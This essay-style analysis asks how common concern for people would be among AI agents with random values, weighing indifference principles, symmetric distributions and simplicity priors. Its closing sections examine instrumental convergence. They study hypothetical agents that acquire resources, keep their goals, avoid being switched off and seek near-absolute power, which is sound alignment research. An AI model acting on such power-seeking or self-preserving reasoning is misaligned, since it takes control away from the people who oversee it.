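Suppose one program aims to maximise the copper it has mined and another aims to minimise the copper left in the ground. In a closed valley, both rank all outcomes the same way, so they count as two if we count programs but as one if we count rankings. Now suppose a million programs aim only for copper and a thousand aim for the villagers to do well. Concern for the villagers appears in about 0.1 percent of the programs, but in half of the rankings if each group has a single ranking.

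Utility functions have their own duplicates, because their scale is arbitrary. The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0 describe the same indifferent miner as 100, 90 and 0. We can remove these duplicates by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, but we still have to choose how to spread the probability over the numbers in between.

Tiny differences create the opposite problem. If we start with one kind miner and one indifferent miner, then divide the indifferent one into ten by favourite hat colour, the kind share falls from one half to one in 11. It seems fair to divide the kind miner by hat colour too, which brings the share back to a half. But many differences don't apply to both miners. For example, putting children first is a way of caring about people that has no obvious counterpart among ways of wanting copper.

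Whether two value systems count as one can also depend on what the agents are able to do. One miner might want the villagers to flourish, while another wants them alive only for her collection. If the miners can affect only whether the village floods, they rank the outcomes identically. Once they can also decide how the villagers live, their rankings differ, and they may then count as having two value systems instead of one.

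### Asking what explains the values

Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by giving equal probability only to possibilities at the most basic level of explanation. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue or green ones, and makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The lamp's chance of being on is 1/2 if we apply the principle to the lamp's two states, but 1/3 if we apply it to the marble's three possible colors. On Huemer's view, 1/3 is right because the marble's color explains the lamp's state.

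The restriction also settles some cases in which both starting points look natural. For example, Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours. The probability that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if every duration is equally likely, but 2/3 if every speed between 50 and 100 miles per hour is equally likely. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the trip took.

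In another of his examples, which is closer to values, someone has made a conscious brain and put it into one of 4 million possible states, of which 100,000 are painful. The physical state explains the feeling, so the probability of pain is 2.5 percent, not the 1/3 that comes from dividing the possible feelings into pain, pleasure and neither and giving each the same probability. By the same reasoning, if 100,000 of 4 million possible brains cared about others, the share would be 2.5 percent, however many kinds of value the 4 million had.

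But something also explains why an agent has the brain it has. The brain may have evolved, or someone may have built it. If we keep following Huemer's rule, we end up asking how often a particular process produces concern, instead of asking about the space of values. Some critics of counting arguments welcome this because they think the only non-arbitrary distribution over AI goals is the one that actual training produces. The question about processes may well be more useful, but its answer will differ for each process, and none of those answers is the share of all possible values that include concern for other beings.

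Huemer admits that his rule leaves some cases undecided and that we may not know which level is most basic. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, finds it unclear how the rule would apply even to the cube factory, because length doesn't obviously explain volume in the way that speed explains the duration of a trip.

Smithson's main objection is that we still have to choose between lists at the basic level. The objection concerns learning from experience, which was Huemer's real interest. Suppose a process produces either A or B each time. Huemer assumes that it has some fixed chance of producing A, and that every value of this chance is equally likely. After *i* As in a row, the probability of another is then (*i* + 1)/(*i* + 2), or 99 percent after 98. But if every *sequence* of As and Bs is equally likely, the probability is always 1/2, and we learn nothing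 from past results.

The difference affects how much we can learn about other minds from humans, the only intelligent species we know and one we didn't pick at random. If every such species has the same unknown chance of developing some concern for others, Huemer's formula gives the next one a probability of 2/3. If every sequence of caring and uncaring species is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. Smithson adds a hypothesis on which the chance was stable until now and is zero from now on. It fits the record as well as a stable chance does, so the record isn't evidence for either over the other. How much we learn then depends on whether we consider such hypotheses and how probable we take them to be at the start.

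### Results that hold for many distributions

We can look for results that hold under many distributions instead of trying to find the one right distribution. Tarsney does this with symmetric distributions, and some of the results are quite definite. Take two outcomes that differ only in whether the villagers live. Swapping the utilities of the two outcomes reverses any preference between them but leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. So if ties have probability zero, exactly half the probability belongs to agents that would rather the villagers lived, whatever else is true of the distribution.

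Without some such restriction, the share could be anything. Mixing a distribution that contains only kind miners with one that contains only indifferent miners can give a share of 30 percent, 99 percent, or any other figure, depending on the proportions. So the argument depends entirely on the reason for excluding other distributions. Symmetry excludes a great many, including one on which agents tend to have simple goals and one on which they tend to want what their makers want.

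A result can also hold under every symmetric distribution and still depend on how we list the outcomes. In the valley, the share is two thirds, but it becomes one third if we divide what happens to the empty land into separate outcomes. Each share holds under every symmetric distribution over its own list of outcomes.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Someone who can't choose between several distributions can keep them all and give a range of probabilities. Philosophers call this *imprecise probability*. For the cube factory, the range is 1/8 to 1/2. For the miner whose weight we don't know, the probability that she spares the village ranges from about 7.5 to 87.5 percent.

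A range of probabilities can be enough to act on. In an online debate about counting arguments, one participant proposed a bet to people who won't put a number on the danger from superintelligence. You win a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does, and we suppose the outcome doesn't affect you in any other way. Refusing seems absurd, which the participant took to show that everyone has a probability in mind. But accepting shows only that your whole range for the chance that it doesn't kill everyone is above about one in 100 billion. A critic of counting arguments replied that someone could turn down bets at close to even odds and still become more willing to bet as the odds improved.

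It is hard to decide which distributions to keep. If we keep them all, the range runs from 0 to 100 percent, and evidence can never narrow it. Even if we had met a hundred kind species, some distributions would still assign a probability near 100 percent to the next one being unkind. To learn anything, we have to exclude such distributions in advance, which takes the same sort of judgement we hoped to avoid by using a range.

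A more radical view is that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance. The probabilities of separate possibilities add up, but the support they have under ignorance may not. "The side is under 1 cm" and "the side is under half a centimetre" could then have the same neutral support, and the cube factory example would produce no contradiction. On this view, our ignorance gives us neither a number nor a range for the share of values that include concern for others.

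### Whether concern is rare on any natural distribution

Many people who grant that no distribution is uniquely correct still expect concern for other beings to be rare under almost any natural one. One participant in the debate imagined drawing an agent's goal at random, with shorter descriptions more probable, and would bet 999,999 to 1 against the agent wanting to build cartoon cat-girls. This participant thought a goal of human happiness was similarly unlikely, and argued that a distribution would have to contain a lot of very specific information to make friendly goals likely.

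The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments. "Almost any distribution" is meaningful only if we have a way to count distributions, and there are infinitely many distributions too. Restricting the claim to "natural" distributions doesn't solve the problem, since both ways of spreading the miner's weight looked natural.

A better version of the defence relies on information instead of counting. If a value system takes 8,000 bits to specify, no simple rule for generating values can produce it often. If one did, we could specify the value system in far fewer bits by stating the rule and then saying which of its common results we meant. So a complete set of human values, if it is that complicated, must be rare under every simple distribution.

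Concern for others, however, is a feature that many value systems share, so a simple rule can produce it often without producing any one of those systems often. For example, a very short rule could make the miner's weight on the villagers' welfare equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and half of all miners would then care about the villagers. Someone who thinks such concern is rare can reply that we had already supplied the specific information by including the villagers' welfare in her utility function. This is fair, but how much information that takes depends on the old question of how briefly an agent's values can refer to people and what they want.

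The defender in the online debate also tried to avoid arbitrary choices by starting from a physical system, a neural network with a quadrillion layers. The defender argued that some of the possible settings of the network's internal numbers would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would produce a friendly one. The critic thought this a more reasonable place to start, but compared it to DNA. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet the critic said it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that reliably leads to legs.

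The comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats a small share of the possibilities as a forecast. But it assumes that legs are rare among the possible sequences, so it doesn't show that the share is large or that it has no definite value. The defender compared the small share to a growing mole with blurred edges, which is a good reason to see a doctor but isn't proof of cancer. The critic agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought we should give them less weight the further they are from how AI systems actually get their goals.

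## The fraction under explicit probability distributions

Anyone who chooses a probability distribution over values can then calculate the share that includes concern for others. The shares below are illustrations. The conditions on the distributions come from the cited works, but the shares do not, and many of the input numbers are arbitrary.

### Conditions meant to express ignorance

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. If her intelligence gives no clue to what she wants, a distribution over her desires shouldn't favour some kinds of desire over others. Gallow turns this into three conditions:

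1. *Equal means.* Every outcome has the same expected utility, because we have no reason to expect Sia to like one outcome more than another.
2. *Symmetry about the mean.* An outcome is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, because we have no more reason to expect a strong liking than an equally strong dislike.
3. *Independence.* Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes gives no information about how much she likes the others. Otherwise the distribution would already assume something about which likings go together.

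A further technical condition in Gallow's appendix ensures that ties between outcomes have probability zero. When readers objected to the distribution, Gallow replied that it was the most natural one and asked what they would use instead.

Tarsney justifies each of the three conditions described earlier. The distribution should be *symmetric* because we have no grounds for partiality between outcomes. It should be *regular* because we can't rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance. And it should be *almost surely non-uniform* because an agent indifferent between all outcomes would have no goals and hardly count as an agent.

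Tarsney deliberately stops there, because ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't clearly justify assuming that utilities are independent or that all utility functions are equally likely.

A distribution can meet Gallow's conditions without being symmetric in Tarsney's sense. Suppose the utility of the outcome in which the miner digs up everything and the villagers die is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the utilities of the other two outcomes are uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6. If the three utilities are independent, all of Gallow's conditions hold. Yet the deadly outcome ranks highest 47 percent of the time, not a third, because its utility varies more. It also ranks lowest 47 percent of the time. Compared with either other outcome alone, it ranks higher exactly half the time.

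### Shuffling the utilities

A symmetric distribution lets us find shares by counting. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses a similar method for reward functions, which give a number to each state an artificial agent can be in. It takes a reward function, shuffles which states get which rewards, and examines what is true for most shuffled versions.

The indifferent miner's utilities were 1, 0.9 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three outcomes in the valley, and a symmetric distribution makes all six equally likely. The villagers' deaths do not rank highest in four of the six, so the best-outcome reading gives a share of two thirds, as found earlier. The refusal reading requires the deaths to rank last, which happens in two of the six, so its share is one third. Any three different numbers would give the same shares, so they hold for every symmetric distribution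 without ties.

"Without ties" is an extra assumption, because Tarsney excludes only agents that are indifferent between *all* outcomes. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes. Half the probability goes to agents that each want one outcome, picked at random, and are indifferent between the other 999. The other half goes to agents without ties. This distribution can still meet all of Tarsney's conditions, but about 25 percent of agents prefer an outcome in which the villagers live to one in which they die, about 25 percent prefer the reverse, and about 50 percent don't care.

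### How many comparisons must come out right

Without ties, half of all value systems prefer the villagers alive in any one pair of outcomes. But someone who cares about the villagers would prefer them alive in many pairs. For example, ten quantities of copper give ten pairs, each with one outcome in which the villagers live and another that differs only in that they die.

Swapping the two utilities within any of these pairs leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged. An agent's ten preferences therefore behave like ten tosses of a fair coin, and all 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely. Only one pattern favours the villagers in every pair, so about 0.1 percent of agents have it. In general, the fraction of agents that want the villagers alive in all of *m* separate pairs is 2^−*m*, and the same fraction want them dead in all of them. The remaining agents have mixed preferences, such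 as wanting the villagers alive if the mine yields 80 tonnes and dead if it yields 90.

The number of pairs grows quickly as we describe outcomes in more detail. If we also specify the answers to ten other yes-or-no questions, such as whether the river is clean and whether the miner gets a new hat, there are 1,024 pairs that differ only in whether the villagers live. The share of agents that prefer the villagers alive in every pair is about one in 10^308. Roughly 95 percent of agents prefer them alive in about half of the pairs, between 480 and 544.

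So under the preference reading, the share is one half if a single comparison is enough, and practically zero if the preference has to hold whatever else happens. The second requirement is closer to what people mean by concern, because people wouldn't call an agent kind if it wanted the villagers alive only if the miner had no new hat.

Harm also comes in degrees. Suppose ten people live in the village, and eleven possible outcomes differ only in how many of them survive, from none to ten. There are about 40 million ways to rank these outcomes, and only one always places more survivors above fewer. An agent is just as likely to have the reverse ranking, in which every additional death is an improvement.

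The refusal reading also becomes demanding when there are more outcomes. An agent that would never harm people, whatever it gained, must rank every harmless outcome above every harmful one. If *k* of *N* outcomes are harmless, the probability of this is *k*!(*N* − *k*)!/*N*!, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × ... × 1. With ten harmless and ten harmful outcomes, that is one in 184,756. (This covers only refusals that show up in how an agent ranks outcomes, so it leaves out an agent that follows a rule about what it may do.)

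The best-outcome reading is much less demanding because it depends only on which outcome the agent ranks first. Each of the *N* outcomes is equally likely to be ranked first, so if people fare well in *k* of them, the share is *k*/*N*.

The figure depends on how rare good outcomes are. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts fully describe an outcome, so there are about a million possible outcomes. If people fare well whenever five particular facts come out right, one outcome in 32 is good, so one agent in 32 has a good outcome as its favourite. If all 20 must come out right, the share is about one in a million. The arithmetic and its weaknesses are the same as in the argument from the complexity of value, but the yes-or-no facts now describe the world instead of the agent's values.

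### Values as weights on features

People who want their villages alive or dead depending on a hat are hard to find. One way to meet the earlier objection, that agents should value similar outcomes similarly, is to give utilities to features of outcomes instead of to whole outcomes. An outcome's utility is then a weighted sum:

utility = *w*₁ × (amount of feature 1) + *w*₂ × (amount of feature 2) + ...

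Each weight *w* measures how much the agent wants more of that feature, and a negative weight means the agent wants less. If copper has a positive weight, the agent likes a world with 91 tonnes of copper slightly more than the same world with 90.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) similarly represents human values as a function of attributes, which can be as abstract as happiness or as concrete as the number of cats. The function doesn't have to be a weighted sum, but more of any attribute always counts as better when the others stay the same.

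*Sign symmetry* is the simplest condition that expresses ignorance in a distribution over weights. It means that flipping the sign of any one weight leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent is as likely to want less of something as more of it. If no weight is exactly zero, half of all value systems give human welfare a positive weight and half give it a negative one.

An agent that puts a positive weight on the villagers' lives prefers them alive in every pair of outcomes that differ only in whether they live. Ten other yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 such pairs, and using weights raises the share of agents that prefer the villagers alive in all of them from one in 10^308 to one half.

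It does so because the agents are much simpler. This example has 2,048 outcomes, so an arbitrary utility function needs 2,048 numbers, while a weighted sum needs only eleven. Weighted sums have zero volume in the space of all utility functions, so a distribution confined to them isn't regular. It isn't symmetric in Tarsney's sense either, because swapping the utilities of two outcomes usually produces a function that isn't a weighted sum. People who want to express ignorance therefore have to choose between leaving every utility function open and assuming that similar outcomes matter to an agent in similar ways.

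### A few features or a million

The share of one half assumes that the agent cares at least slightly about everything. Suppose instead that there are a million features, human welfare is one of them, and an agent cares about only ten, picked at random. Human welfare then has some weight in 10 of every million value systems, and that weight is positive in half of those. So out of every million value systems, 5 include concern for humans, 5 are hostile to them, and the other 999,990 are indifferent.

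This is close to Yudkowsky's picture, in which most possible agents have no opinion about people. But the result depends on how many features concern people. If 100 of the million features do, such as people's health, safety and friendships, about 500 in a million value systems give at least one of them a positive weight. Some of these value systems might not count by the weight reading's original standard, since an agent could want people to have long friendships and not care about anything else that happens to them.

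We can also estimate how strongly agents that care about all million features would care about human welfare. Suppose each agent has one unit of weight to divide among the features, every division is equally likely, and a coin toss decides whether each weight is positive or negative. The average weight is a millionth in size. Almost every agent gives human welfare a weight larger than a trillionth in size, and about half give it a positive weight that large. But only about 23 in a million give it a positive weight above 1/100,000, which is ten times the average size.

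Under this distribution, minimal concern is very common and stronger concern is rare, roughly as Christiano's argument from messy preferences suggests. But minimal malice is just as common. And concern with only a small weight may bring other beings no resources, as in the example of the peaches and apples.

For the same reason, the share under the best-outcome reading depends heavily on which outcomes are possible. If the agent could set each feature as high or low as it liked without affecting the others, its favourite outcome would have high human welfare whenever human welfare had a positive weight, which is half the time. But if all the features draw on the same resources and require the same amount per unit, the agent would put everything into the feature with the largest positive weight. If the distribution is symmetric across features, the chance that this feature is human welfare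 is about one in a million.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related result about an agent whose utility function includes only some of the attributes people value. In the paper's model, if the agent keeps increasing its utility until the world settles into one state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

Including all the attributes isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues show this with a restaurant run by an artificial agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy worse ones and serve more. Under some ways of weighing the two, its favourite plan gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible, even though it would always prefer happier customers for the same number of meals. This shows that such value systems exist, but Cross and colleagues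 say explicitly that it doesn't show how likely they are.

### Why malice is as common as concern

Malice was as common as concern in all of these comparisons because the distributions were symmetric, not because of anything about people. A symmetric distribution can't favour an outcome in which people live over one in which they die, and a sign-symmetric distribution can't favour wanting people's welfare over wanting their misery. The same equality would hold for wanting more or fewer paperclips or cats.

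A symmetric distribution can make kindness and malice both rarer or both more common, but it can't make kindness common and malice rare. Both are rarer when only ten features matter, for example, because more agents are indifferent. Anyone who expects more kindness than malice needs a reason to think the distribution is asymmetric, such as a fact about how agents come to have their values.

### The simplicity prior

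We can also assign probabilities to descriptions of value systems. Suppose a computer program describes each utility function, and we write programs at random by tossing a coin for every 0 or 1. A particular program of 100 bits then turns up with probability 2^−100, and one of 101 bits is half as likely. This is the *simplicity prior*. (For the probabilities to add up properly, no complete program may be the beginning of another.)

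Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964 for predicting sequences of data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the formula, which applies to utility functions too:

*P*(*u*) = the sum of 2^−*length* over all programs that produce *u*

So a utility function is more probable if it has a shorter program or if more programs produce it. The shortest program usually contributes the most to its probability. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes weighting all utility functions equally, if there are finitely many, or giving less weight to those with longer descriptions.

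A *random utility function* often means one drawn from a simplicity prior over programs. In its simple version, this prior includes programs that never finish running and programs that describe goals no agent could pursue in practice, and it gives extremely short programs a very large part of the probability. People can amend the prior to deal with these problems, but each amendment is another choice that may change the fraction of utility functions that include concern for other beings.

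Suppose a 100-bit program describes an agent that wants only copper, and adding concern for the villagers takes 20 more bits. The longer program's probability is 2^−120, about a millionth (2^−20) of the shorter one's. If adding concern takes 20 more bits for every value system without it, and concern arises in no other way, about one value system in a million includes it. In general, adding a concern that takes *b* more bits to describe multiplies the probability by about 2^−*b*.

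Twenty bits is less than computers usually use to store three letters of English, but it is enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. If human welfare is already on such a list of features, as in the earlier example, the program can refer to it in 20 bits. If it isn't, the program has to describe what people are and what is good for them. At 40 bits, the share would be about one in a trillion.

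There may also be many ways to include concern. If any of a thousand different 20-bit additions would be enough, their probabilities add up to about one in a thousand. So asking how many bits concern takes is misleading if it implies that only one form counts.

Concern and malice are about equally complicated, so the simplicity prior doesn't favour concern over malice either, unless the language makes one shorter to express. If subtracting the villagers' welfare took one more bit than adding it, malice would be half as common as concern.

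### Choosing the language

The length of a description depends on the language. Neth compares two sequences, one all zeros and the other ten zeros followed by ones. In Python, the first takes a shorter program. But someone could design a language in which switching from zeros to ones after the tenth place was a basic operation, and the second sequence might then take the shorter program. Both languages can express everything a computer can compute.

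Computer scientists make the choice precise by specifying a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Cross and colleagues point out that one can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes by choosing a suitable machine.

A small change to the language shows this. Suppose value systems that include concern for people have a total probability of one in a million in some language, and we add one bit to the start of every program. If that bit is 1, the agent wants only human welfare, whatever the remaining bits are. If it is 0, the computer reads the remaining bits in the old language. Everything the old language could describe now takes just one more bit, but value systems that include concern for people have slightly more than half of the probability.

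We can just as easily rig the language to make concern rarer. Suppose an agent wants only copper unless the first 100 bits are all 0, in which case the computer reads the rest in the old language. The share that includes concern then falls from one in a million to about one in 10^36.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a similar trick on AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a simplicity prior to predict how the world will respond to its actions. For any policy, they construct a prior that gives high probability to a world where departing from that policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy, however pointless, as long as the reward it expects from doing so isn't too close to zero. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the punishment isn't real.

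The invariance theorem may do little to limit this problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so changing machines changes the length of descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits. But a 100-bit translator already allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that the theorem helps when we fix two machines first and then describe longer and longer sequences, since a fixed difference matters less and less per bit. If we start with one sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between its two description lengths "can be literally anything". Asking how probable concern is under a simplicity prior resembles the second case.

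Defenders of Solomonoff's method also reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Neth describes a proof that different versions of the prior converge with more data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that for any continuation of a short sequence, some machine predicts it, but considers this a problem only for short sequences.

The reply works for predicting the weather because weather records can make different priors converge. We have no such records of what a random agent wants. Observing one agent for long enough might bring the priors into agreement about that agent, but the share of all possible value systems that include concern for others would still depend on the language we started with.

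The *Treatise* also suggests putting what we already know, perhaps all scientific knowledge, in front of the data. A value system's description could then refer to people briefly, as it could for a mind that already has the concept of a person. This might make concern much more common under the prior, but it would also shorten references to millions of other things, from ants to copper. We would still have to decide which language to write the knowledge in.

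We also can't easily avoid the choice by picking a natural machine. Leike and Hutter say that researchers have tried to identify one and are not close to an answer. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) instead spreads probability over all the machines, and proves that the resulting priors form the same class as the priors from single machines. Averaging over machines therefore gives us another prior of the same kind, and we still have to decide how much weight each machine gets.

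The choice of language matters less if concern takes a very long description. Simple rules can't often produce a value system that takes 8,000 bits to specify, and a similar limit applies to languages. If describing a particular concern takes 8,000 bits in one language and only 20 in another, describing the second language in the first must take at least about 7,980 bits. Someone who thinks concern is rare can reasonably call the second language rigged, though programs that translate ordinary programming languages are often far longer than 8,000 bits.

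The same defence doesn't work if concern takes only 20 bits to specify. A change of language that takes a few dozen bits to specify could make concern very common or extremely rare, and the change would be too small to show that the language was rigged. If concern can be as simple as pointing at people and what they want, the simplicity prior hardly constrains how common it is until someone justifies a particular language.

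The table lists the main shares. On the preference, weight and refusal readings, a corresponding form of malice is about as common as concern, except in the last row.

| Distribution | Reading of concern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, no ties | Preference, in one pair of outcomes | 1/2 |
| Symmetric, no ties | Preference, in all of 10 separate pairs | About 0.1% |
| Symmetric, no ties | Refusal, with 10 harmless and 10 harmful outcomes | 1 in 184,756 |
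| Symmetric, no ties | Best outcome, with *k* good outcomes out of *N* | *k*/*N* |
| Sign-symmetric weights on all of a million features | Weight, of any size | 1/2 |
| The same, with one unit of weight divided at random | Weight, above one 100,000th | About 23 in a million |
| The same, with all features competing for resources | Best outcome | About 1 in a million |
| Sign-symmetric weights on 10 of a million features | Weight, of any size | 5 in a million |
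| Simplicity prior, concern takes 20 more bits | Weight, of any size | About 1 in a million |
| Simplicity prior, language rigged for human welfare | Weight, of any size | Just over 1/2 |

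## What an agent with random values would do to others

Strong concern for people is rare under most of these distributions, but agents that lack concern harm people only if they have some reason to. For example, an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay has no desire to harm anyone in Norway.

Many people who worry about AI expect it to harm the Norwegians anyway, because of *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom defines this as the claim that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying alive, keeping one's goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. The sand counter would count faster with more machines. It could make them from metal in Norway, and the people there might try to switch them off. Sparing those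 people might take less than a billionth of the agent's resources, but an agent that doesn't care about them has no reason to give up even that.

The idea that some things are useful whatever one wants is much older than the worry about what an agent with random values would do to others. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin compares it with John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which a reasonable person would want whatever else she wanted from life. Rawls used that idea to argue for fair institutions.

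### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow finds two claims in Bostrom's definition. The first is that things like resources and technology would be useful to an agent that had them. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, is that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. For example, a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

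Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It could first improve its own mind or take you apart for your atoms, but either would delay the milk.

Perhaps a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would always be worth doing. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already guessing at the agent's desires. This is a good reply for an agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible. But an agent that wanted to deliver as much milk as possible over the next million years might well spend the first century acquiring cows.

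Sharadin thinks the first claim is unclear too, because whether an act promotes a goal depends on the alternative. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry if you would otherwise stand in the rain, but not if you would otherwise stand under a canopy. Buying a dairy might promote delivering the milk compared with doing nothing, but not compared with walking to the store. Sharadin argues that this undermines the case that seeking extreme amounts of resources promotes almost every goal. Sharadin also thinks any reasons to seek so much are probably very weak.

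### A single choice

Gallow works out what Sia, the superintelligence from the previous section, would choose if her desires were random. If she has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. Her utilities are symmetric about their mean, so the difference between the two acts' expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. If Sia can only kill the villagers or dig around them, she has a 50 percent chance of killing them.

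Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose the utilities of all outcomes come independently from the same bell curve. An act with one certain outcome has that outcome's utility. An act with several possible outcomes has an average of their utilities, which tends to be less extreme. So the certain act is more likely than an uncertain one to be the best of the available acts, and also more likely to be the worst.

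Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its outcomes, adding them up and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, an act with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and an act with four scores 0.5. In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Acts that score 1, 0.71 and 0.5 would produce those percentages.

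This doesn't clearly favour killing people. A world without them might be more predictable, but the result of trying to kill them could depend on how they fought back, which is hard to predict. The effect can also be too small to matter. Gallow points out that someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

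Gallow also proves that when Sia has *n* acts to choose from, she chooses any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1). The act has an even chance of beating each of its *n* − 1 rivals, and if it beats one, it probably has a high utility, which makes it more likely to beat the others. The minimum is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four, but only about one in 524,000 for 20. The same minimum applies to sparing the villagers and to killing them.

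Sia has no general preference for resources in these results, largely because Gallow assumes that her utilities for different outcomes are independent, even when the outcomes differ only in which shovels she used. If her utility were instead a weighted sum of features, new shovels would usually help, because she could get more of the feature with the largest weight. The result about two acts is therefore no evidence that agents with simpler desires would leave Norway's metal alone.

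### A series of choices

When one choice leads to another, Gallow does find a tendency on Bostrom's list, which is to keep one's current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, or change her desires so that she will choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new desires. She will change her desires only if she likes the last outcome best. Gallow shows that she is more likely than not to keep them, and that the probability that she keeps them is two thirds if the utilities of the three outcomes come from the same distribution.

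An agent with random values also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. She takes the first prize only if she likes it better than all nine others, so she has a 90 percent chance of waiting.

A plan that gives Sia more choices later can also be more likely to kill her. In another of Gallow's cases, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so a Sia with random desires who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. Killing everyone might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to create new decisions for her to make.

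### Power as a wider range of options

Tarsney defends a version of the claim that most agents would seek power, in which an agent's power is the range of *lotteries* it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose a miner can only dig around the village, and someone offers her explosives that would let her dig up everything. If she accepts, she can still dig around the village, and she can also destroy it or toss a coin to decide between the two.

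If such miners have random values and none is indifferent between the options, half would rather dig up everything, and they accept the explosives. The other half have no use for explosives. If that half decide at random whether to accept, three quarters of all the miners end up with explosives, and two thirds of those who have them use them.

Tarsney proves four general results about agents with random values who choose between two positions:

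1. If the first position offers every lottery the second does and some others, the agent is more likely to choose the first.
2. If the first position extends the second one's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Whatever the agent would pick in the second position, it can do slightly better in the first by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.
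3. If the first position would include all the second one's lotteries after some outcomes swapped places, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second.
4. If the first position would extend the second one's range in every direction after such a swap, the agent is more likely to choose the first, but not certain to.

The second result also implies that an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain more power. Tarsney applies the results to survival. An agent that stays alive can usually bring about whatever would have happened after its death, by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

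This assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it is alive and idle or dead. Likewise, the miner's figure of three in four assumes that she doesn't care about unused explosives. If she does care whether they are in her shed, as Sia may well, there are three outcomes instead of two, and accepting can lead to two of them, so she accepts two times in three. Both figures are above one half, so Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They agree that random agents lean towards options that lead to more options, but Tarsney is more willing to call this power.

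Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents would choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the other nine with about 8 percent each.

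An easy-to-please agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of about 0.92. A hard-to-please agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and still consist almost entirely of either kind of agent.

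The ranking matters less if an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would want that power unless it already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behavior of an agent that might dominate the world than to that of an agent with many strong rivals.

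An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

An agent with absolute power brings about its favourite outcome. If its values are drawn from a symmetric distribution without ties, the chance that people fare well is the share of outcomes that are good for them, as on the best-outcome reading. So the tendency to seek power makes this share more important, but we need some other way to find out how large it is.

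### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a general tendency to seek power would not be enough for a catastrophe, because many agents would have to seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

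The example shows that an agent can want power without doing whatever it takes to get it. But concern for others and for rules stops Thorstad, and most agents with random values would lack that concern. An indifferent agent might still leave the bank alone if it had something better to do, like the agent fetching milk.

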